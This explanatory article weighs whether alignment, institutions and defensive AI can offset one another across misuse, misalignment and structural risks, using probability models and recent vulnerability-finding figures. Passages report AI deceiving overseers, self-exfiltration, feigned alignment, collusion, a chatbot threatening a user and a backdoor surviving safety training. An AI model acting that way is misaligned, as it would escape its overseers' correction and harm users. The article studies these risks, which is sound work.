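# Can aligned AI and strong institutions make up for other weaknesses in AI safety?

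## What does it mean for one protection to make up for another?

AI safety is the study of how artificial intelligence could cause serious harm and how people can prevent it. Much of the work is technical and concerns how AI systems behave. Other work concerns the companies that build these systems and the governments that regulate them. Some of it, such as fixing insecure software, would be worth doing even if AI did not exist.

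These efforts are unlikely to succeed equally well, so it matters whether success in one can make up for failure in another. For example, the world might be able to tolerate weak regulation if AI systems reliably did what their developers intended, or unreliable systems if governments kept development slow. Whether it could depends on the danger and on what "make up for" means.

### Three routes to catastrophe

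Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) groups harms by their cause, and in particular by who, if anyone, has bad intent, because a hostile person calls for different precautions from a hostile AI system. The paper focuses on severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as a system that performs at least as well as the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks.

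Three of their areas are the routes by which AI could lead to catastrophe. Misuse occurs when people deliberately use AI to cause serious harm, such as when a hacker uses it to help attack critical infrastructure. Misalignment occurs when an AI system pursues goals that its developers did not intend. Shah and colleagues give the example of a system whose confident answers withstand human overseers' scrutiny, even though the system "knows", in a very broad sense of the word, that they are wrong. Structural failure is harm that arises from competition, incentives or weak institutions, with no single actor at fault. For example, developers in a race might each cut safety work for fear of falling behind. Reforming one developer would not end the race, because the others would continue.

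Shah and colleagues also list mistakes, such as an AI system that runs a power grid and burns out a transmission line because it has no information that the line needs maintenance. Three routes are enough for this question because the researchers expect mistakes to be much less likely than misuse or misalignment to cause severe harm, and expect ordinary engineering practice to reduce that risk further.

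The routes overlap. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it copy itself out of its developer's computers. That would involve both misalignment and misuse, so a protection against either could stop it.

### Whom an aligned system answers to

Aligned AI is AI that reliably does what its legitimate principals intend. A principal is a person or organisation on whose behalf the system acts, so whether a system is aligned depends on who its principals are. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines misalignment as a tendency to conflict with the intentions of developers, users, specific communities or society as a whole, depending on the context. These groups want different things, so a system can satisfy one while frustrating another.

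The word "legitimate" rules out some of the people who might gain control of the system. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) reproduces parts of the guidance that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. The guidance uses "principal hierarchy" to mean the pattern of trust that Claude should extend to the parties it deals with. It treats the hierarchy as compromised if somebody steals the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or if a group inside Anthropic tries to bypass the company's official process for deciding how to train it. On this account, a thief is not a legitimate principal. But legitimacy depends on how someone came to direct the system, and a person who gained that role properly can still want something terrible.

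For this reason, "aligned" does not mean "harmless". *Position: The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) argues that the techniques for aligning a model with a set of values work whatever the values are, so a malicious actor could use them to build a tool for censorship and manipulation. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that aligned AGI would create a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse, although they think alignment methods that do not add to this risk are possible in principle.

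Alignment does protect against many harmful requests from ordinary users, because current systems refuse them. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) points out that alignment training will often lead a system to refuse a principal who has malicious intent, though such a person can also attempt a jailbreak, an input that defeats the model's safeguards. But a system that refuses is still doing what its developer intends, because the developer chose to put its own prohibitions above the user's wishes. Refusals therefore offer no protection against a developer that trains the prohibitions out, or against a government that compels a developer to do so. Shah and colleagues define misuse as harm that a user causes against the developer's intent, which excludes these cases. A definition that covers anyone who deliberately uses AI to do serious harm includes them, and is better for judging what alignment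 protects against.

Good intentions are not sufficient either. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that even aligned systems do not necessarily make a society safe. It cites work on how individually safe AI systems can undermine institutions when organisations deploy them at scale. Companies in a race would still be racing even if each had an AI system that did exactly what the company wanted.

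### Compensation in the total and causal protection

The claim that one protection makes up for another can mean two things, and writers do not always distinguish them. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the chance of catastrophe over some period is 6% from misalignment and 4% from misuse, or about 10% in total. (Adding the risks is accurate enough when they are small.) Researchers then discover a better way to train AI systems, and the risk from misalignment falls to 2%, which brings the total to about 6%. A government might reason that it can now relax its precautions against misuse and let that risk rise to 7%, because the new total of about 9% would still be lower than the original 10%.

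The better training compensates for the added misuse risk only in the total. It does nothing to prevent misuse, and the risk of an attack on the water supply is higher than before. Misalignment contributed six percentage points to begin with, so even perfect alignment would let the government accept at most six points of additional misuse risk without raising the total.

Now suppose the better training also gives defenders a system they can trust to find and repair faults in software, so attacks on infrastructure fail more often. The risk from misuse falls from 4% to 3%, although nobody has taken any other step against it. Strength on one route has reduced the risk on another, and that reduction of one percentage point is an offset.

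Reducing any risk lowers the total, so saying that one protection makes up for another in that sense tells us little. The causal claim can be false, because it depends on a mechanism, and we need evidence that the mechanism works. Shah and colleagues mention two possible mechanisms. AI systems could lower the risk from misuse by hardening society's defences, for instance by rapidly patching weaknesses in critical infrastructure. And if developers knew how to align a model to any target they chose, regulators could require models to follow loosely worded rules that no programmer could write as code, which would help with structural failure.

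Strengthening one protection can also increase other risks. The forum essay *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* suggests that people would probably use a solution to alignment to build AGI that follows human orders. Unless somebody prevented others from building such systems, many parties would come to own one, and whoever attacked first would probably win. On that account, solving alignment would increase the danger from other sources. Whether aligned AI or strong institutions can make up for weaknesses elsewhere therefore depends mainly on how each protection affects the other risks, and only secondarily on how the risks add up.

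### The three pillars model

*Three pillars for avoiding AGI catastrophe* (LintzA, 2022), posted in August 2022 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, tries to describe how protections trade off against each other. LintzA is the forum name of Alex Lintz, an independent AI governance researcher and affiliate of the think tank IAPS. Lintz proposed that avoiding catastrophe takes a sufficient combination of technical alignment, careful deployment decisions, and coordination between the organisations that could deploy AGI. These pillars are types of protection and do not match the routes one to one. Technical alignment addresses misalignment, coordination addresses structural failure, and deployment decisions bear on both. Lintz described three levels of success for each pillar.

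| Pillar | Strong success | Partial success | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical alignment | Someone finds an accessible solution without clear drawbacks before anyone can deploy AGI | A capable group finds a solution some months or years after the first developer could deploy | A solution might take decades longer than that |
| Deployment decisions | Leaders can always tell a real solution from a false one, and they wait when they should | Leaders are fairly good at telling the difference and adopt the best available tools | At least one organisation would deploy an unsafe system |
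| Coordination | Nearly all countries agree on the danger and control access to computing power | Cooperation, or one developer's strong lead, keeps undue pressure off decision-makers | There is strong pressure to deploy unsafe systems |

LintzA supposed that the world survives if its scores on the three pillars add up to at least 100 points. It could get there through partial success on all three, with scores of 33, 33 and 34, or almost entirely through one, with scores of 90, 5 and 5. As an example of the second case, LintzA imagined that researchers stumble on a complete solution to alignment that any developer can easily adapt to its own systems. Competition is intense and leadership is poor, but developers adopt the solution anyway because even poor leaders can see that it's a good idea.

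In this scheme the pillars are partial substitutes: each can replace some of another but not all of it. LintzA held that the world generally needs at least a minimum on each, since even a cheap and simple solution to alignment does no good until the leading developers use it. A pillar below its minimum becomes a weakest link, and points gained on the others add nothing. LintzA left open where the minimum lies, whether 70, 20 and 10 would be just enough, and even whether "50% success" on a pillar means anything. The points are therefore an aid to thinking rather than a measurement. Even so, the general idea has been useful to people comparing policies, and *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* likewise judges three broad strategies by how hard alignment turns out to be and how soon powerful AI arrives.

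Another of LintzA's scenarios relies on institutions for safety. The United States government dominates AI, shuts down competing projects as they appear and declines for years to deploy the AGI it could build. Researchers work on alignment throughout but never find a way to tell whether a system is aligned. Public pressure builds, and after a decade of delay the head of the project declares that the latest system is probably safe, deploys it, and everyone dies. How much the delay helped depended entirely on the research that people completed during it.

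The model combines both meanings of "make up for". The split of 33, 33 and 34 is compensation in the total, because a point on any pillar counts the same, and gaining it need not affect the other pillars. LintzA's mind-reading example is causal compensation. If researchers could reliably read an AI system's intentions, that might be worth 60 points for technical alignment. It would also make another 60 points for deployment decisions easy to get, since any developer could check whether its system was safe.

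LintzA also expected success on the pillars to be correlated, because a more competent world would do better on all of them. We therefore can't multiply a 10% chance of success on each of the three pillars to get a one in a thousand chance of succeeding on all of them. But this correlation doesn't mean that success on one pillar makes up for failure on another. If good government produces both sound alignment research and sound coordination, the two will appear together even if neither contributes to the other.

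### What changes if defenders can contain a misaligned system

The scheme depends on LintzA's stated assumption that deploying unaligned AGI would almost certainly kill everyone and that no one would be able to stop it. A protection therefore has value only if it acts before deployment. The scheme gives no credit for any defense that secure computer networks, vaccines or friendly AI systems might provide against a hostile AI after that. The assumption also narrows what counts as success. A commenter on the post proposed further conditions for a good future, including that humanity avoids catastrophic conflict and misuse on the way to AGI and then uses aligned AGI well. LintzA had already listed whether deploying aligned AGI amounts to total success as a question for later work.

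Other commenters questioned the assumption. One asked what would happen if people could keep the first one or two generations of AGI under control, by restricting what the systems may do or by detecting most of their deception. Other protections would then matter too, including a society's ability to detect and fight AI systems that seek power, cybersecurity that keeps such systems from getting money and weapons, and robustness against biological attack.

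A second commenter, drawing on the views of the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, proposed replacing "deploying unaligned AGI" with "deploying an unaligned system that is capable of taking over". Under this change, the world still needs its 100 points at some time, but that time is no longer fixed. Weaker systems may do damage before then, or they may help with alignment research and demonstrate the danger convincingly. They may also make a takeover harder, so that only a more capable system could manage one. In effect, the total the world needs at any given time varies with the strength of its defences. The commenter did not think that defences could postpone the need for a full solution forever. LintzA agreed that a variable danger level would be an interesting addition to the model.

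Experience so far fits the commenters' version. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an early version of one leading chatbot told a user that it could blackmail, hack and ruin them, which nobody had intended. This misaligned system was in public use, and no catastrophe followed. But the chatbot was in no position to take over anything, so the incident does not test the hard case, and the report describes it as unclear whether such incidents foreshadow worse ones.

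Once containment is possible, at least for a time, three mechanisms could produce a causal offset. Aligned AI can find weaknesses before attackers do or help people monitor other AI systems. Slower development, or pacing, whether by company choice, law or treaty, can give researchers time while alignment is still weak. Of the three, pacing depends least on anyone's ability to fight a misaligned system, because it acts before the system exists. Defensive technology, from more secure software to protection against engineered diseases, can make it harder for people or machines to cause harm.

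## How is the size of an offset worked out, and when is it zero?

People have to calculate the size of an offset because they can't measure it by running history twice, once with a protection and once without. The result depends on how separate protections combine into overall safety and whether they tend to fail at the same time.

### From weakest link to best shot

Economists face a similar problem with public goods, such as clean air, which everyone can use without leaving less for others. They traditionally assumed that the amount available to a community is the sum of what its members contribute. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) describes two other rules. Under the weakest-link rule, the community gets only the smallest contribution, as when each person looks after one link of a chain. Under the best-shot rule, it gets only the largest, as when many people pursue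 the same goal and one success is enough for everyone.

Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, apply all three rules to AI safety. Countries can pool their work on standards for safety assessment, so contributions add up. Monitoring is closer to a weakest link, because unsafe development in one country can endanger the others, as an outbreak of disease can. A breakthrough in formal verification (proving mathematically that a program behaves as specified) would be a best shot, because only one group has to find it and the others can then adopt it.

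Many cases fall between these rules. Cornes and Hartley (2007), in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games*, use a formula that covers the whole range. For three routes it is:

S = (w₁·x₁^r + w₂·x₂^r + w₃·x₃^r)^(1/r)

Here S is overall safety, each x is the strength of protection on one route, from 0 to 1, and each w is that route's weight. The number r determines how easily strength on one route makes up for weakness on another. Economists call this a constant-elasticity formula because the ease of substitution, 1/(1 − r), stays the same however strong the protections are.

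Suppose protection has a strength of 0.9 against misalignment, 0.9 against misuse and 0.3 against structural failure, and each route has a weight of one third. With r = 1, the formula is an ordinary average, and S is 0.70. With r = −1, we take the reciprocals of the strengths (1.11, 1.11 and 3.33), average them to get 1.85, and take the reciprocal of that to get 0.54. As r approaches 0, the formula becomes the geometric mean, which here is the cube root of the product of the three strengths. S approaches the smallest strength as r falls without limit (the weakest-link rule) and the largest as r rises without limit (the best-shot rule).

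| Rule | Overall safety | Gain from raising one 0.9 to 1.0 | Gain from raising the 0.3 to 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average (r = 1) | 0.70 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| Geometric mean (r near 0) | 0.62 | 0.022 | 0.063 |
| r = −1 | 0.54 | 0.011 | 0.095 |
| Strict weakest link | 0.30 | 0 | 0.100 |

Under the simple average, an improvement adds the same amount whichever route it comes from. Further down the table, improving the weak route adds more and improving the strong routes adds less. Fixing a weak route can also add more when the other routes are stronger. With r = −1, raising the weak route from 0.3 to 0.4 adds 0.095 when the other two are at 0.9, but only 0.052 when they are at 0.5. Cornes and Hartley describe the same effect for contributors to a public good, where a higher total makes each person's contribution more productive when r is below zero.

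Weighting the contributions by rank is another way to describe the middle of the range. In a correction to the 1983 paper, Hirshleifer (1985) ranked the contributions from smallest to largest and gave the smaller ones more weight. Weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 would put our example at 0.54, the same value the constant-elasticity formula gives when r = −1.

None of this establishes the value of r for AI, and a "strength" of 0.9 has no natural unit. The formula also describes only compensation in the total, not offsets.

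### Putting probabilities in place of strengths

Both gaps are easier to deal with if strength is defined precisely, for example as the chance of getting through a period without a catastrophe on that route. The way the parts combine then follows from how the risks relate to each other, rather than being a matter of choice.

Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% from misalignment, 10% from misuse and 15% from structural failure (all invented numbers). If the risks are independent, meaning that whether one catastrophe happens doesn't change the chances of the others, the chance of avoiding all three is 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.85, or 61.2%, and the total risk is 38.8%. This is the geometric-mean case in another form, because multiplying the chances of avoiding each risk ranks any two situations in the same order as taking their geometric mean.

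If alignment research goes badly and the risk from misalignment rises to 25%, a government would have to cut misuse risk from 10% to 4% to keep the total at 38.8%, because 0.75 × 0.96 × 0.85 is again 61.2%. A five-point rise in misalignment risk therefore requires a six-point cut in misuse risk. Eliminating misuse risk entirely would offset a rise in misalignment risk to 28% at most. Beyond that, the government would need to reduce structural risk as well. At 30%, for example, the total would be 40.5% even with no misuse risk.

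Independence is an assumption, and a different one gives a different rule. Suppose the same carelessness lies behind every catastrophe, so that any future with a catastrophe from misuse or structural failure would also have one from misalignment. The total risk would then follow a strict weakest-link rule. It would be 20%, the largest of the three risks, and eliminating misuse would not reduce it. At the other extreme, no future would have more than one of the catastrophes. The risks would then add up to 45%, and reducing any of them by one percentage point would reduce the total by one point. The total must therefore be between 20% and 45%.

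### A defender that works only if alignment succeeds

These calculations reallocate risk within a budget. There is an offset only if one protection changes the risk on another route, so we have to add the mechanism by which it does so.

Suppose an aligned AI defender would halve the risk from misuse, from 10% to 5%, by finding software faults before attackers do. Suppose also that alignment succeeds in 80% of worlds and that misalignment leads to catastrophe in the other 20%. The defender lowers misuse risk only in the worlds where alignment succeeds. In the others, the risk stays at 10%, or rises if the system helps the attackers. Averaged over all worlds, misuse risk falls to 6% at best, so the offset is at most four percentage points. More generally, the offset is the chance that the mechanism works multiplied by the reduction it brings when it does. If alignment succeeded in only 40%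 of worlds, the offset from the same defender would be at most two points.

The total risk falls by slightly less, from 38.8% to 35.4%, because some of the attacks the defender stops would have happened in worlds that suffer a structural catastrophe anyway.

This defender's offset against misalignment itself is zero, because in the example misalignment catastrophes happen only in worlds where alignment failed, and those are the worlds without a working defender. A plan that relies on aligned systems to catch misaligned ones may therefore count the same success twice. It makes sense only if some systems can be trustworthy while others are not, perhaps because two developers use different methods or because an older, weaker model is easier to trust than its successor. The estimate should use the chance of having a trustworthy defender *given that* a dangerous system exists, which could be much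 lower than the chance that alignment succeeds overall. A stockpile of vaccines, by contrast, still works if alignment fails.

### When protections fail together

The defender example is an extreme case of a shared failure, in which one cause defeats several protections at once. Engineers use several safeguards to avoid relying on any single one, an approach called defence in depth. People often picture it as a stack of Swiss cheese slices, where an accident happens only if the holes line up.

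A danger gets past several layers of protection only if every layer fails, whereas a catastrophe can happen through any one route. Correlation between layers therefore raises the total risk, while correlation between routes lowers it, as the 20% case above shows.

Suppose that three layers each fail 10% of the time. All three fail together 0.1% of the time if their failures are independent, but 10% of the time if they are perfectly correlated, in which case two of the layers add nothing. Even a little correlation can greatly increase the risk. If a single cause disables all three layers 1% of the time, and their other failures remain independent, each layer can still fail 10% of the time overall, but all three now fail together about 1.1% of the time, roughly eleven times the independent figure. Adding more layers that the same cause would disable could not bring this below 1%.

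Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, ask how far this problem affects alignment research. They compare one technique that fails 1% of the time with ten that each fail 10% of the time. If the ten are independent, they all fail together once in ten billion times. If they are perfectly correlated, they all fail together 10% of the time, ten times as often as the single better technique.

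To see which picture is closer to the truth, they chose seven alignment techniques and seven conditions that might defeat them, and judged each pairing by argument and from published research. The conditions are:

- developers who won't pay the cost of safety;
- AI capabilities that become extreme or jump suddenly;
- systems that start pretending to be aligned early in training;
- collusion between AI systems;
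- emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task such as writing insecure code makes a model misbehave much more widely;
- tasks whose results are hardly easier to check than to produce;
- systems that carry the lessons of alignment training into new situations in dangerous ways.

Three of the techniques are cheap and fit the way companies already build models. They are reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's outputs; a version in which another AI system does the rating; and weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. Dung and Mai judge all three vulnerable to the same five conditions: capability jumps, early deception, emergent misalignment, results that are hard to check, and dangerous generalisation. Using all three together therefore protects much less than using three techniques with different weaknesses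 would.

Two other proposals, Scientist AI and iterated amplification, have the fewest weaknesses in the analysis but cost a lot. Scientist AI is a design for a system that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own. In iterated amplification, a person breaks hard tasks into parts for AI systems to solve, and developers then train a stronger system on the results. Dung and Mai expect private companies to avoid both for fear of falling behind, and suggest that publicly funded projects might do better. The good score for iterated amplification is uncertain, because their table lists it as safe from deception and collusion, while their text says that the systems working on the separate parts may be prone to both.

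Debate and representation engineering fall in between on cost. In a debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. Representation engineering finds the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and changes them. The two have largely different weaknesses. Debate might expose a deceptive system that had learned to fool representation engineering, while representation engineering copes better with collusion and emergent misalignment. But the table lists both as vulnerable to dangerous generalisation, along with every other technique except Scientist AI, so this one problem might defeat nearly all the layers at once.

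These are judgements about where failure is possible, without probabilities. Two techniques can share a weakness and still fail on different occasions, so the table doesn't show how correlated their failures are. There is some experimental evidence that layers do fail together. Dung and Mai cite a 2024 study in which Hubinger and colleagues planted a hidden trigger in a model and found that three standard kinds of safety training, used together, could fail to remove the behaviour it set off.

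A mediocre protection can be worth more than a good one if it fails for different reasons than the protections already in place. If one layer fails 10% of the time, adding a second that fails equally often, and always on the same occasions, leaves the risk at 10%. Adding one that fails 30% of the time, independently of the first, lowers the risk to 3%. Dung and Mai left monitoring and governance out of their comparison, but they consider such approaches promising additions because they work so differently from training techniques.

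Institutions and alignment can also fail for the same reason. Competition could lead a developer to reject a costly alignment technique and its government to reject a treaty that would slow everyone down. As with the three pillars, a forecaster can't simply multiply the two chances of failure.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, reports that most current models of AI risk assume their parameters are independent, and calls this assumption "rarely justified". For example, a system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it escape detection. Modelling these connections is hard because their number grows quickly (five parameters have ten pairs, and ten have forty-five) and the strength of each is unknown. Jackson and colleagues suggest building several models with different assumptions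 and looking for results that hold across them. Two models might give very different estimates of a risk but both show that the same precaution would reduce it most, which may be enough for a decision.

### AI Survival Stories

*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, is the most explicit attempt to combine alignment and institutions in one calculation. It starts from an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Destroying humanity here means causing extinction, a drastic fall in population that lasts for thousands of years, or the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. Humanity survives if either premise is false, and the paper describes two ways for each to be false.

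| Survival story | Why humanity survives | Main difficulty, according to the authors |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful | Progress has been fast, and talent and money keep arriving |
| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans the research that would make AI extremely powerful | Developers are in a race that no single one can stop |
| Alignment | Powerful AI systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity | Competition for resources and control gives AI systems reasons for conflict |
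| Oversight | People reliably detect and disable systems that would destroy humanity | Safety has to be almost perfect for thousands of years, and every method relies on something fallible |

The stories work as layers, so one success is enough to prevent doom. Cappelen and colleagues estimate the chance of doom by multiplying four probabilities: that there is no technical plateau, that a ban fails, that alignment fails, and that oversight fails. Each probability after the first assumes that all the earlier layers have failed.

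Someone who gives each story a 50% chance of working if the earlier ones fail gets a 6.25% chance of doom. A pessimist who gives each story 10% gets about 66%, and a strong optimist who gives each 90% gets 0.01%. The pessimist's chance of success on each story is a ninth of the optimist's, but their estimates of doom differ by a factor of 6,561. An "alignment fan" who gives the four stories 10%, 20%, 50% and 40% gets 21.6%. Cappelen and colleagues don't endorse a single figure, but they think the difficulties with each story make it hard to get below about 5%. If the two plateaus together have an 80% chance of saving us, alignment and oversight together need a 75% chance of working in the remaining cases to bring the risk down to 5%.

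This method is correct however correlated the layers are, provided that each probability is conditional on the earlier layers having failed. But people may fill in the numbers as if the earlier failures made no difference. If alignment has failed, the systems being overseen are hostile and may be trying to avoid detection. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge that conflict between AI systems and humanity creates problems for both layers. Suppose the person who gave every story 50% realises this and lowers the chance that oversight works to 20%. The chance of doom then rises from 6.25% to 10%. If all four layers always failed together, it would be 50%.

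The failure of one safety layer can raise as well as lower the probability that another succeeds. Cappelen and colleagues imagine that in 2030 a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city. Because nothing terrible happens, no one intervenes to stop AI from becoming more powerful, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the technology and destroys humanity. If the technology had failed in 2030, the disaster would have made people more likely to stop AI from becoming more powerful. Cappelen and colleagues do not conclude that people should let accidents happen, since accidents do harm and may not lead to a ban.

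How long oversight has to work matters as much as how many layers it has. If the years are independent, a 0.1% annual risk of disaster adds up to a 63% chance over a thousand years. This is partly why Cappelen and colleagues are pessimistic about oversight. A plan to buy time may need only a few decades, and over that period the same annual risk would add up to a much smaller chance of disaster.

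In this model, "alignment" also means more than doing what people intend. If a system obeyed a terrorist group's order to kill everyone, that would count as a failure of the alignment layer. The estimate for that layer therefore includes some of the misuse risk, although readers may assume it covers only engineering.

### Dividing money between risks

Anyone who sets a safety budget has to decide how much weakness to tolerate on each route. *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, 2025) works out the best way to divide money when survival requires avoiding all of several independent catastrophes, and tests whether people come close to it.

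In their model, each dollar spent on a risk adds a fixed amount to the chance of surviving it. The goal is to maximize the product of the survival chances. For each risk, we divide the present chance of survival by the amount the whole budget would add to it. A low ratio means the risk is serious, cheap to reduce, or both. Money goes first to the risk with the lowest ratio. Once spending raises that ratio to match the next lowest, money goes to both risks, and so on until the budget runs out. Risks with high ratios may get nothing.

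We can try this on the invented risks of 20% for misalignment, 10% for misuse and 15% for structural failure. Suppose the whole budget would cut either misalignment or structural risk by ten percentage points, or misuse risk by five. The ratios are 8 for misalignment (0.80 divided by 0.10), 8.5 for structural failure and 18 for misuse. The best plan spends 75% of the money on misalignment, 25% on structural failure and none on misuse, which cuts the total risk from 38.8% to 31.1%. An equal three-way split would leave it at 32.5%.

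The starting point matters more than one might expect. Elga and colleagues consider two catastrophes, one that humanity has a 4% chance of surviving and another that it has a 40% chance of surviving. Raising the 4% to 9% is better than raising the 40% to 80%, because the chance of surviving both is then 3.6% (9% of 40%) rather than 3.2% (4% of 80%).

Participants in the experiment were recruited in the United States through an online platform and asked to imagine running an organisation that works to reduce existential risk. Each participant divided a hypothetical $100 million between three risks in each of six problems, out of a set of 120. The results cover the 2,072 people who finished and passed an attention check.

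In the first experiment, 783 participants spread the money too evenly. On a measure of evenness where an equal three-way split scores about 1.10, the best plans averaged 0.83 and the participants' plans averaged 1.03. Participants responded fairly well to how cheaply money could reduce a risk, but much less to how bad the risk already was. In a simple rule fitted to their choices, they gave cost-effectiveness about 80% of its ideal weight and the present chance of survival only about a quarter of its ideal weight.

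Presenting the problem differently didn't help. A second group of 797 saw the effects of spending as increases in the chance of avoiding each disaster. A third group of 492 also saw the factor by which the whole budget would multiply that chance, which is nearly the answer to the problem. Both groups' allocations were very similar to the first group's. Of the people who started in the third group, 59% failed the attention check, compared with about a third in the others. Elga and colleagues therefore recommend showing decision-makers complete spending plans, each with its effect on the total risk, so that nobody has to combine the separate projects in their head.

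The participants were members of the public, and officials who handle risk for a living might do better. The model also leaves out diminishing returns, which would favour spreading the money more widely. The model gives a strong reason to favour the most dangerous route only when the risks are large. If the risk from misalignment is 20% and the risk from misuse is 10%, cutting the first by one percentage point is worth about 12% more than cutting the second by the same amount. If every risk were below 1%, the difference would almost disappear, and the money should go wherever it removes the most risk.

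The risks in the experiment were independent by design, and spending on one had no effect on the others, so there were no offsets. A real budget should also count any offsets. If a dollar spent on alignment also reduces misuse, the calculation above undervalues that dollar.

### Is there a minimum that nothing can replace?

People's preference for even splits is a reason to be careful with the intuitive idea that every route needs some minimum of protection, whatever happens on the others. The three pillars model assumes something similar for its pillars. The argument for routes is that any one of them can lead to catastrophe by itself, and strong protection on the others does not close it, so if protection on one route falls below a certain level, nothing elsewhere can make up for the weakness.

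The constant-elasticity formula supports this only when one route has a strength of zero. If r is zero or negative, overall safety is then zero, however strong the other routes are. (If r is 0.5, strengths of 0.9, 0.9 and 0 still give 0.40.) But if strength is a chance of survival, zero means certain catastrophe, which few people need to be persuaded to avoid. At any strength above zero, improving the other routes still raises overall safety, except under a strict weakest link.

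Probability theory does provide a higher minimum. The chance of avoiding every catastrophe can't be greater than the chance of avoiding any particular one, so a society that wants a total risk of at most 10% has to get the risk on each route down to 10% or less, however small the risks on the other routes are. But this minimum depends on the target, and it applies to the risk on the route, not to any one way of reducing it. If alignment research leaves the risk from misalignment at 25%, slower development or better containment might still bring it down to 10%. The argument excludes this possibility only because its second step assumes that strength elsewhere does nothing to reduce the risk on the weak route, and that assumption is what is in dispute.

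The case for minimums is stronger within a single protection. Oversight, as Cappelen and colleagues describe it, requires people both to detect a dangerous system and to disable it, so even perfect detection doesn't help if no one can switch the system off. But people can easily mistake a missing step in one protection for proof that no other protection could take its place.

To tell a true minimum from a weakness that is only hard to offset, researchers could hold the weak protection fixed and strengthen the others. The risk stops falling at some point if there is a true minimum; otherwise it keeps falling, but each further reduction takes more strengthening. A developer could run a small version of this test by training a model to attempt sabotage, then adding monitoring, limits on its access and human review, one at a time. If sabotage succeeds less and less often, these measures are making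 up for some of the missing alignment. If its success rate levels off, that would be evidence of a minimum but not proof, because the added measures might all fail for the same reason. The developer should then try a measure that works in a different way, and also check whether a slightly better-aligned model makes the existing measures effective again.

We can't learn much from a test like this about systems far more capable than the one tested. Jackson and colleagues point out that modellers usually check a risk model against past events, but the catastrophes in question have not happened.

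Sometimes it makes no practical difference whether a weak route is below a true minimum, where nothing can offset it, or is just very hard to offset. With r = −10, the example of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 gives an overall safety of 0.33, and raising one of the strong routes to 1.0 adds less than a millionth. A government should then work on the weak route in either case. The distinction matters most when nobody knows how to improve the weak route. If alignment research were stuck below a true minimum, the only safe choice would be not to build the dangerous systems. If the weakness were just very hard to offset, a large investment in other protections could be worthwhile.

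## Can aligned AI protect against people who attack with AI?

In the invented example above, an aligned defender halved the risk from misuse by finding software faults before attackers did. Computer security is the best place to check whether this happens in practice, because both sides already use AI and several organisations publish counts of the faults they find and fix. It is also a field that fairly favours defenders. Copying a software fix to millions of computers costs almost nothing, whereas defending against a biological attack requires making and delivering physical goods, such as vaccines.

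Many break-ins start with a vulnerability, a flaw that lets an outsider do something the software's owner didn't intend. Defenders have to find the flaw, confirm it is real, write and release a fix (a patch), and get people to install it. If an attacker gets in anyway, someone has to notice and respond. An attacker only has to find one unpatched flaw and write a program that exploits it.

### Models find flaws quickly

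Language models' scores on CyberGym, a test of how well models can find known vulnerabilities, rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Models also find new flaws in widely used software. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them as high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of all the high-severity Firefox flaws fixed in 2025.

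A month later Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing with Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and other partners. It gave the partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that was not available to the public, so that they could repair important software before attackers had a model as capable. By 22 May, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity.

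OpenAI runs a comparable programme called Daybreak and has automated some of the later steps. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes a run in which AI agents confirmed 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system and wrote patches for them. These flaws let someone with limited access to a computer take much fuller control of it. The run cost $1.2 million at OpenAI's prices for its models, or about $1,270 per flaw.

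### Most reported flaws still wait for a patch

By May, Anthropic said that progress depended on how quickly people could verify, disclose and patch flaws, and no longer on how quickly anyone could find them. Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard that gives an idea of the backlog in open-source software. Anyone can read and reuse the code of such software, which often depends on a few maintainers with little time.

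| What has happened to the flaw | Number by 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Claude models found a possible flaw | 37,966 |
| An outside security firm reviewed it | 6,376 |
| The firm confirmed that it was real | 6,009 |
| The maintainers received a report | 5,087 |
| The maintainers acknowledged the report | 3,635 |
| The maintainers released a patch | 629 |

The outside firms had reviewed about one possible flaw in six, and Anthropic describes this human review as the bottleneck. Only 1,862 of the reports sent to maintainers had gone through it. Anthropic sent the other 3,225 directly, in some cases because maintainers had asked for unreviewed findings. Maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws reported to them.

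That share had not grown since the spring. By May, maintainers had patched 75 of 530 serious flaws, or 14%, according to Anthropic figures cited in an article on longform.social. Some maintainers had asked the company to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. The two figures are only roughly comparable, because the earlier one covers only serious flaws and most of the reports in the later one were less than six months old.

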